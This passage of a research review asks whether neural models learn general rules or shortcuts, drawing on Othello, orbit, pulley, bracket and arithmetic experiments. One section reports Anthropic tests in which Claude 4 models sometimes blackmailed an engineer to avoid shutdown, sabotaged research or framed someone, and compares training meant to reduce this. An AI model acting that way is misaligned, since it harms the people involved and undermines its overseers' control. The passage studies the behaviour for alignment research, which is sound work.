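The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did much better on the same tests. It scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every rate of detours. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5% of its games stayed legal with a 10% chance of random detours. The behavioural tests therefore support the findings from the probes and interventions for the random-game version.

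### Testing what a model learns next

Knowledge of a system should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read anything off the activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1. All move sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
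2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, which means training it a little further to predict the labels.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.

The labels are random, so no prediction for an unseen board is right or wrong. The test instead measures whether the predictions follow the boards:

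R = probability of the same prediction, given the same board

D = 1 − probability of the same prediction, given different boards

The researchers rescaled both measures so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means a perfect score. Both are needed because a model that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R but a D of 0.

The paper also tests a simpler system, called a lattice, where a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. The table compares models trained on sequences from each system with models that started the labelling task from random weights.

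| Model | Lattice: R | Lattice: D | Othello: R | Othello: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on sequences clearly helped the LSTM on the lattice. On Othello, it left the transformer's R unchanged and lowered its D, even though more than 99% of the transformer's top moves were legal.

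The models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. For pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, the transformer's D was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four architectures showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board, they often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves.

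*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model would track squares that don't affect the next legal moves. Such a square gets no direct training signal at that point in the game, but it can get two indirect ones. First, the model can use the stored information at later positions in the sequence, so storing it may reduce later losses. Second, the model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one point in the game also runs at others. As this account predicts, probes recovered squares that matter for the next move better than squares that don't.

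The inductive bias probe may also test something other than what a model has stored. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, a model that records all 64 squares perfectly might well give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, because similar boards usually have similar answers. The probe's labels are random, so this would be a mistake and would lower D. Such a model could also record the order of the moves and might rely on that order after fine-tuning, which would lower R.

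Results on more natural tasks support this reply. In the same study, training on move sequences raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%, and at judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half from 86% to 97%. So the transformer had learned something from the moves that helped it answer new questions about the board. Across the five architectures, models that did better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on these tasks, though five is a small sample for a correlation.

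### From orbits to forces

The best-known part of the study is about planetary orbits, whose shapes Johannes Kepler described in the 17th century and Isaac Newton later explained with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates. The model predicted orbits in new solar systems accurately, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

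They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they searched for formulas that fit the model's predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

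In the test on our own solar system, the model did not need to know the planets' masses, because the researchers scaled the forces in each orbit to the same maximum. It only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. A planet's mass would have been hard to infer from the coordinates, since a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same orbit around a much larger sun. But the researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better.

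The result is good evidence that a model can predict orbits accurately without being able to apply Newton's law to a new task, but it doesn't show that the model predicts orbits by a shortcut. Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits without using forces, and they work for planets not yet observed. A regularity can therefore transfer to new solar systems and still be of little help with a different task.

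### General-purpose models and pulleys

Most of these models were trained on a single kind of sequence, so their failures may not extend to large language models, whose training text includes Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most predictions were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned the law but failed to apply it here.

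Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested general-purpose models on pulley systems. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. It depends on how the ropes and pulleys are connected, and some pulleys only change the rope's direction. The models received the code for drawing each diagram instead of a picture, so they had to work out the arrangement from coordinates.

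In the first experiment, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems shown in 810 diagrams. The answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates rose mainly with the number of pulleys and were largely unaffected by irrelevant details such as ceiling height. Counting pulleys is a useful heuristic, since systems with more pulleys often have a greater mechanical advantage.

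The next two experiments held the number of pulleys constant. When the models had to choose between a working system and one with its parts placed at random, they chose correctly 81% of the time on average. Their explanations were less accurate. In a typical case, GPT-4 chose the right system, but its explanation was that this system had more pulleys, when both had three. Robertson and Wolff then used systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o chose correctly 55% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's small advantage seems to be due to chance, because it did not tend to get the same pairs right when the researchers swapped left and right.

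These models could apparently detect a jumble but not work out how force travels through a connected system. The cause is less clear, because a model might understand pulleys and still fail to reconstruct the diagram from its drawing code. Asking which parts each rope touches would help show whether a model had failed to reconstruct the diagram or to reason about the pulleys, like the comprehension check for base 9.

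The models in the pulley study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can do much more with unfamiliar systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are behavioural evidence that a general-purpose model can learn how a new system works, but the scores don't show whether it represents a game's state the way Othello-GPT represents its board.

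## What makes training produce a constraint rather than a shortcut?

The Manhattan and Othello models that handled detours were trained on random walks or random games, unlike the ones that failed. All of them were transformers, so the variety of the training data may explain the difference, but the data sets also differed in other ways. A better-controlled experiment varies one property of the data at a time and checks which mechanism the model has learned.

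Melody Li and Taylor Webb ran such an experiment in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt instead of two:

- "cup, pen, cup, hat, jar" follows ABA, so the next item is "hat".
- "cup, pen, pen, hat, jar" follows ABB, so the next item is "jar".

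The real items were arbitrary tokens. As in pretrained models, symbol abstraction heads marked the example's third item with its role, and later layers used that mark to choose the answer.

### Swapping the roles

To find out whether a model relies on such a mark, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should therefore reflect the rule and not the tokens. They then changed the activations at the third item of a new ABA prompt, in every layer at once:

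new = old − average for ABA + average for ABB

The prompt is still "cup, pen, cup, hat, jar", but a model that uses a general representation of the role should now answer "jar". ABB prompts get the opposite change. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the answer the other rule would give.

A high flip rate is good evidence of a reusable role, because the activations at the third item can't contain the finished answer. In a transformer, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, since a model might represent the role in a form that simple averaging misses.

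### More varied data

| Property of the training data | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

Models trained on only 200 examples memorized them and failed on new ones, so an ordinary test would have detected this failure. The models with small vocabularies solved new prompts and had a flip rate near zero.

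A model trained with 50 tokens may memorize the answer to each example. There are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible complete examples, and each occurs about 400 times in the two million training prompts, so the model could learn separately for each one whether to pick the first or second of the last two tokens. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples. The training prompts can include at most 1% of them, so memorized answers would be useless on most new prompts. Memorization is only a guess at the method, which Li and Webb describe as a solution based on simple token statistics.

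Some of the rise in the table may come from longer patterns rather than from more rules, because the set of ten rules uses patterns of five items, such as ABCBA, while the set of two uses patterns of three.

The last row of the table matters most. Li and Webb call the share of tokens tied to a single role the role-token bias. At 100% bias, half of the vocabulary occurs only as A in training and the other half only as B. If "pen" is a B token and is the third item, the rule must be ABB and the answer must be the last token. A model can solve every training prompt this way without comparing any two tokens. At 0% bias, this shortcut doesn't work because any token can take either role.

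The flip rate fell from 98% at 0% bias to near 0% at 100% bias. Models at both extremes scored near the ceiling on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, so in-distribution accuracy could not have distinguished them.

The 98% flip rate is a little puzzling, because the training curves for this comparison come from models with 100 tokens, and unbiased two-rule models with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5% in the vocabulary comparison. Part of the reason may be that the bias comparison used five million distinct training prompts instead of two million. The drop from 98% still comes from a single series of models.

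Li and Webb also tested behaviour directly by reversing the roles, so that the A tokens occurred only as B and the B tokens only as A. The patterns were still ABA and ABB, but a model that inferred the rule from the third token's usual role would infer the wrong one. Models trained at 100% bias with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, while models with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias.

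Even a cue that predicts the answer perfectly throughout training doesn't always produce a shortcut. With 10,000 tokens, the shortcut requires learning each token's usual role separately. Comparing the third item with the first two works for every token, so the constraint is probably easier to learn.

The effect was similar but weaker for entity binding, where the researchers swapped the binding tags instead of the roles. The flip rate fell from 100% without bias to 44% with complete bias.

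Variety in position can matter as well. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses how transformers learn an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. According to the analysis, which mechanism the model learns depends on how varied the distances between the relevant tokens are in training. If the distance never varied, for example, a model could copy from a fixed position.

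### Mechanisms that appear late

Li and Webb measured the low flip rates for small vocabularies when accuracy first reached 95%. When they kept training those models, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With a 50-token vocabulary, this took about 6.5 times as much training as the rise in accuracy.

This resembles grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. The best-known example is modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 if the clock has 12 hours. A small network trained on some of the possible sums first memorises them and gets most others wrong. After a long period without visible progress, it begins to get the others right too. In 2023, researchers who examined the inner workings of such a network found that it had learned a method much like the Clock in language models, and that this method had been forming gradually before accuracy on new sums rose.

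Unlike the addition network, Li and Webb's models first learned a solution that already worked on new prompts, so the later change of mechanism hardly affected test accuracy. An experimenter tracking only test accuracy would have noticed grokking in the addition network but missed this change. Accounts of grokking often give a large role to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising many separate answers. Li and Webb trained without it, so something else must have caused the late change in their models.

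Model size affected which mechanism the model learned. With 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer with about 0.5 million parameters already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged, compared with 0% for the standard model with 86 million. The smaller model took longer to solve the task, but it seemed to learn the symbolic mechanism without first learning the statistical one. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

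Longer training can also have the opposite effect. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined models that first find a general solution and later memorise their training data. These models learned to continue sequences from K different chains, each a random process with its own probabilities for the next symbol. The time between the general solution and the start of memorisation grew roughly as

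time ∝ 1 / (7,000 − K)²

Increasing the number of chains from 1,000 to 4,000 would therefore make the general solution last four times as long, and with about 7,000 chains the model would never begin to memorise. That threshold is an extrapolation, as is a second estimate of about 5,000 based on how many chains the models memorised. If these estimates are right, more training would turn a general solution into a memorised one only if the training data contained too few different chains.

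### How much architecture matters

One reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to neural networks is that transformers have features that help with systematic behaviour. Attention compares tokens, which suits tasks that involve deciding whether two items match, and its separate queries, keys and values might let a model distinguish a role from its contents.

Li and Webb removed these features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% in transformers that used the same numbers for queries, keys and values, and in transformers with separate MLP weights for each position. Replacing the usual comparison between tokens with a small learned network gave about 90%, with more variation between runs. Finally, they removed attention and trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which receives all the tokens as one long list of numbers. It reached 100% in all five runs.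 As with the transformers, its flip rate fell as the bias increased, and at 100 tokens it failed the reversed-role test in the same way.

This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need attention to learn a solution that transfers to reversed roles. The evidence about the perceptron's mechanism is weaker. Because the perceptron has no separate activations for each token, Li and Webb had to add the role signal to its entire internal state. That signal might have carried an instruction such as "choose the last token" instead of the role of the third item. They accept that it is still an open question how a perceptron implements the mechanism.

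Architecture doesn't seem to decide whether a network can learn the constraint in this task, but it can still influence which solution a network finds first. The transformer needed about 20,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, and the perceptron about 40,000. Every prompt had five tokens, so the experiment did not test whether a perceptron could apply the rule to examples in new positions. The tiny transformer reached the symbolic mechanism directly because of its design, and depth and weight decay affect which bracket rule small transformers learn. Architecture also affected how models extrapolated the rules of artificial languages in the study by Mészáros and colleagues.

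### Hiding a cue

If varied data works by making a shortcut unreliable, then removing the shortcut's cue from the input should work too. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tested this with two learners built on the same six-layer transformer design. Both learners evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One learner saw the full record of earlier steps, while the recursive learner saw only the current subproblem and the answers to the smaller subproblems within it.

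The full-record learner did much worse than the recursive learner on calculations longer than those in training. Both trained on records of up to 595 tokens, and both solved at least 99.6% of new expressions within that range. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the recursive learner scored 99.3% and the full-record learner scored 24.5%. That failure doesn't show what the full-record learner had learned, so the researchers planted known shortcuts in the training data.

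In one case, every expression had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with result z. During training, the researchers chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A learner could do the last addition or copy the 3 from earlier in the record. In testing, Y was no longer chosen this way. If z is still 3 but Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, and copying gives 3.

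| Planted cue | Full record: accuracy in testing | Full record: answers that match the cue | Recursive learner: accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result that equals the answer | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Whether the answer's position in the record is odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Both learners had scored 100% on new expressions in which the cue still worked. When it no longer worked, the full-record learner's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7% across all six cues, while the recursive learner scored at least 86%. Most of the wrong answers were the ones the cue predicted, so they reflected a shortcut rather than general confusion.

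A standard bound from learning theory explains why the full record does no harm on familiar problems. If a rule takes L bits to describe and fits all n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a 1,000-bit rule that fits the examples has an error rate of at most 0.7%. A learner that prefers short descriptions will instead choose a 200-bit shortcut that fits the same examples, and the shortcut's error rate is at most 0.14%. Both bounds assume that test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they give no reason to prefer the correct rule when the source changes.

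The recursive learner succeeded because it had no access to the cue. After squaring 3 twice, it received only the result, 1, which could also have come from 1, 7 or 9. The researchers also tried a version in which the returned result revealed z. The recursive learner could then learn the shortcut too, so they excluded that version from the main comparison. Hiding information is therefore useful only when the designer knows which information is irrelevant. This is easy to determine for arithmetic with a known decomposition but much harder for ordinary text, where an earlier sentence may be a distraction or may be essential to the answer.

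### Does the lesson hold in large models?

The models in these experiments were small, and each learned one artificial task. Developers of large models face a similar problem when they try to teach good conduct, because training can't cover every situation in which a model might misbehave. In one set of fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour away, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took an unethical option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

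| Additional training | Tokens | How often the model took the unethical option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, where it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of cases with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

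In the advice data, a user described a dilemma in a chat and Claude gave advice. In the tests, Claude faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. Despite this difference, 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of test-like cases.

The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the tests reduced misconduct on the tests but not in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on cases like those in a test can make the test less informative, because the score improves while the wider misconduct remains. Judging Li and Webb's biased models by in-distribution accuracy has the same flaw.

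Variety alone doesn't explain why the advice transferred. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the model took the unethical option 19% of the time, nearly as often as with no additional training. The advice still concerned the same kinds of dilemma, so its quality mattered a great deal. In Li and Webb's experiments, by contrast, the training answers were always correct and only their variety changed.

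Another Claude experiment comes closer to testing diversity. The researchers took chat exercises about harmful requests, kept the users' messages and added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools. The tools were never useful for the request, but including these versions improved test results by a small, significant amount. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

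These results show that trained behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but the researchers measured only behaviour, so we don't know what changed inside the model. A single general concern for ethics could produce these results, and so could many narrower habits that happen to cover both the tests and the audit. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

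Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an Anthropic researcher's broad judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits the earlier findings. Kutasov and colleagues found their best data after trying many versions, and the obvious first attempt, 30 million tokens of good behaviour in cases like the tests, barely worked even on those tests. Their success shows that broad transfer is possible, but Lindsey's statement suggests developers still can't count on it.

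## Can internal evidence predict how a model will behave on new inputs?

Developers can't test a model on every input, but researchers who know how it works should be able to predict where it will fail. Suppose interventions suggest that a model matches each verb to the nearest noun. The model should then wrongly write "the key to the cabinets are" but correctly write "the key to the cabinet is". If it uses "is" in both sentences, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if it fitted the original data well.

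Interchange interventions test predictions about what happens when a researcher edits activations, but users change the prompt. Predicting the effect of a new prompt is also a good safeguard against maps that fit any algorithm, because there is no reason to expect that a map trained to produce the required answers after an edit will also predict where the unedited model goes wrong.

### Two rules for brackets

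Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules gave the correct label for every training string:

Equal count: o(n) = c(n)

Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

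Every training string satisfied either both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "((()". The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an improper order, such as ")(", which breaks the nesting rule at the first symbol. A model that only counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them.

The researchers trained 270 models, varying the number of layers from one to three, the number of attention heads, the weight decay, the initial weights and the order of the examples. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Only three rejected every string, though 28 rejected at least 90%. Li and colleagues regard rule-following as all or nothing because the models form clusters,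 but many models fall between the clusters, especially those with three layers.

A separate cluster of 18 models used a cruder rule on the test strings, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting those that began with a closing one. They can't have labelled ordinary strings this way, because the rule accepts all the valid strings but also about half of the invalid ones, and so would score only 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer models did go through a phase in which their accuracy on the test strings matched the rule's. By the end of training, the only models that still followed it on those strings were 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. A shortcut can therefore determine how a model behaves on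 new inputs even when it has no visible effect on familiar ones.

Depth strongly influenced which rule a model learned. One-layer models never learned nesting, two-layer models tended to learn it, and three-layer models varied widely. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, so it did not consistently favour one rule as the simpler. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the examples could shift a model's accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 points.

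### Reading the rule from attention

To predict the rule without using the test strings, Li and colleagues examined attention on familiar strings. The models give their answer at an end-of-string marker, so the researchers measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket from that marker. A bracket is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. A model that only counts doesn't need this distinction, so such a head suggests that the model checks nesting.

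Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most test strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most test strings did not have one.

The researchers also made predictions about models they had set aside. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

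| Evidence used | New models, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When models were trained with familiar settings, knowing those settings gave better predictions than internal evidence did. Internal evidence became useful when the settings were new.

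Li and colleagues also studied 79 small language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in training, and every model converted new sentences of that kind perfectly. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

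This time the researchers looked for a head that, just before the question begins, usually puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary. They found that 59 of the 79 models had one. Of those 59, 76% mostly applied the correct, hierarchical rule, and 85% of all the hierarchical models had such a head, which implies that about 53 of the 79 models were hierarchical. Predicting "hierarchical" for every model would be right 67% of the time, and using the head raises this only to about 72%. One likely reason for the small gain is that the researchers identified the heads on familiar sentences, where the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that simply finds the first auxiliary would look the same.

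### Predicting individual answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which answers a single model would get right. They started from mechanisms that other researchers had identified. One task asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $4 and $9? Item: $6." The model compares the price with each bound and answers yes if both comparisons succeed. Huang and colleagues used prompts that the model answers correctly to search for the directions in its activations that carry the result of each comparison.

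Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed these results for a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, such as a question about whether an item at £5 costs between £3 and £8. Save the activations that should carry the result of the lower comparison, which is "above the bound".
2. Insert them into a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as whether an item at $2 costs between $4 and $9. The answer there is no, but only because the price is below the lower bound.
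3. Check whether the answer changes to yes, as it should if the inserted activations mean "above the bound".
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. As with interchange intervention accuracy, the score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer.

A low score suggests that the model did not compute the comparison properly, so its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the result of the comparison from the same directions. The score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any result. For example, the method predicts a correct answer if the classifier gives "above the bound" a probability of 98%, and an error if it gives 55% to "above" and 45% to "below".

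Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other four tasks were working out which of two people receives an object, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. For each task, they chose two prompt changes that made the model less accurate, and the table shows one of them. Each score is an AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

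| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, another currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Two people, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City's country, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

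Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage on the Harry Potter task is within the variation between runs. Value probing usually did worse, scoring 0.78 on the price task and 0.61 on the names.

The price task shows why scores on familiar prompts are a poor guide to which method to trust. On ordinary dollar prices, the last-token probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Changing the currency sign reduced the probe's score by a third but hardly affected counterfactual simulation. The probe had apparently learned a shortcut itself, relying on some feature of familiar prompts that happened to correlate with correct answers.

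The near-perfect score on names may be less useful than it looks. In that task, the expected result of a swap can come from either the prompt or the model's own answer. If it comes from the prompt, whoever runs the method can already check the answer directly. If it comes from the model's answer, the method may miss an error that the model makes consistently. For example, a model that misread £5 as £50 might compute a clear but wrong result, and every swap would then agree with it.

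A method with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. The model still answered 91% of the price questions correctly after the currency changed. Suppose a method flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

### Does a useful signal have to be a cause?

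Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict how it will behave. Li and colleagues found an apparent counterexample in their bracket models, which had two main kinds of hierarchical attention head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend more to the brackets that aren't violations. Models with either kind tended to reject improperly nested strings.

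To find out whether the heads helped, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. The sign-matching heads were therefore evidence that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they hindered it from doing so. In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

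A by-product of learning a rule can be evidence that a model has learned the rule, even if it doesn't help carry the rule out. Similarly, geneticists can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without supposing that hair colour affects pain. The sign-matching heads may be such a by-product, or they may work on familiar strings and malfunction on the test strings. The test strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a typical sign-matching head pays more attention to the brackets that are not violations, which might make an invalid string look valid.

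This counterexample is weaker than it first appears, however. The heads that hindered the rule had been classified by their behaviour on the test strings, whereas the forecasts used heads classified by their behaviour on familiar strings. When the attention of those heads was spread evenly, accuracy on the test strings tended to fall for both kinds. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to violations on the test strings. The signals behind the forecasts therefore mostly did support the rule in the bracket models, although in the question-forming models a signal still predicted behaviour without having a detectable causal role.

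Knowing that an internal feature affects the answer is not enough to predict errors either. Huang and colleagues found directions in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these early results equally well whether or not its final answer is correct.

The two studies also predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many models and can find a sign that tends to accompany a rule, but their method needs a large group of similar models whose behaviour is already known. Huang and colleagues compare many prompts in one model and can detect when a mechanism fails, but someone has to identify the mechanism first. When they knew only part of it, as with multiple-choice questions on many subjects, their method's advantage was small.

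Causal evidence is generally the better basis for predicting how a model will behave on a new kind of input. If the answer depends on a feature, changing that feature should affect the answer. A feature that merely accompanies a rule is as unreliable as the cue behind a shortcut. But causal tests on familiar inputs can also mislead, because a component that seems unimportant in those tests may matter a great deal on other inputs. Spreading attention evenly lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect was only weakly related to the effect on the test strings.

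Li and colleagues accept that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Such a pattern may be good enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the model. But it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because a successful prediction doesn't show which computation was responsible. Prediction is still a demanding test of a proposed mechanism, since a wrong account will often predict the wrong failures.

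### Arithmetic written in words

Models reuse many of the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, words and code. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of reuse predicts success. It gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

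For each format, the researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to a model's preference for its answer to a problem such as 44 + 22 over its answer to 44 − 22. The top 1% of neurons formed the circuit. This procedure uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it doesn't need an answer key.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
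|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were better at arithmetic in English. De Varda and colleagues could also predict whether a model would solve a single problem. A model almost always got a problem in words wrong when it hardly used its digit circuit, and was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, though it still often failed. Using the circuit seems close to necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, so this evidence predicts failure better than success.

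The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures its uncertainty, is a much simpler signal than use of the digit circuit and predicted correctness at least as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness on English problems, and circuit use accounted for 11.0%. On Spanish problems, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Circuit use still added information that entropy lacked, and it predicted correctness at least as well as probes trained on labelled answers.

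This result means circuit overlap can be used without setting a threshold for when two circuits count as the same. It doesn't show what the shared neurons compute, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) reports the related finding that models which use a consistent circuit across variations of a task generalise better to longer problems and new structures.

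### Truth signals that weaken with rewording

Some researchers hope to detect false statements by training probes on a model's activations. These probes often fail on statements unlike those in their training data, but they may simply have learned a poor cue. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore both trained and tested new probes on altered statements. If these probes also do badly, the model's activations must separate true from false statements less clearly, at least in the places probed.

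They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation weakened when the researchers added typos or stray punctuation, or changed the word order to resemble the speech of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). It weakened more as the text became less probable to the model, which they measured by its perplexity:

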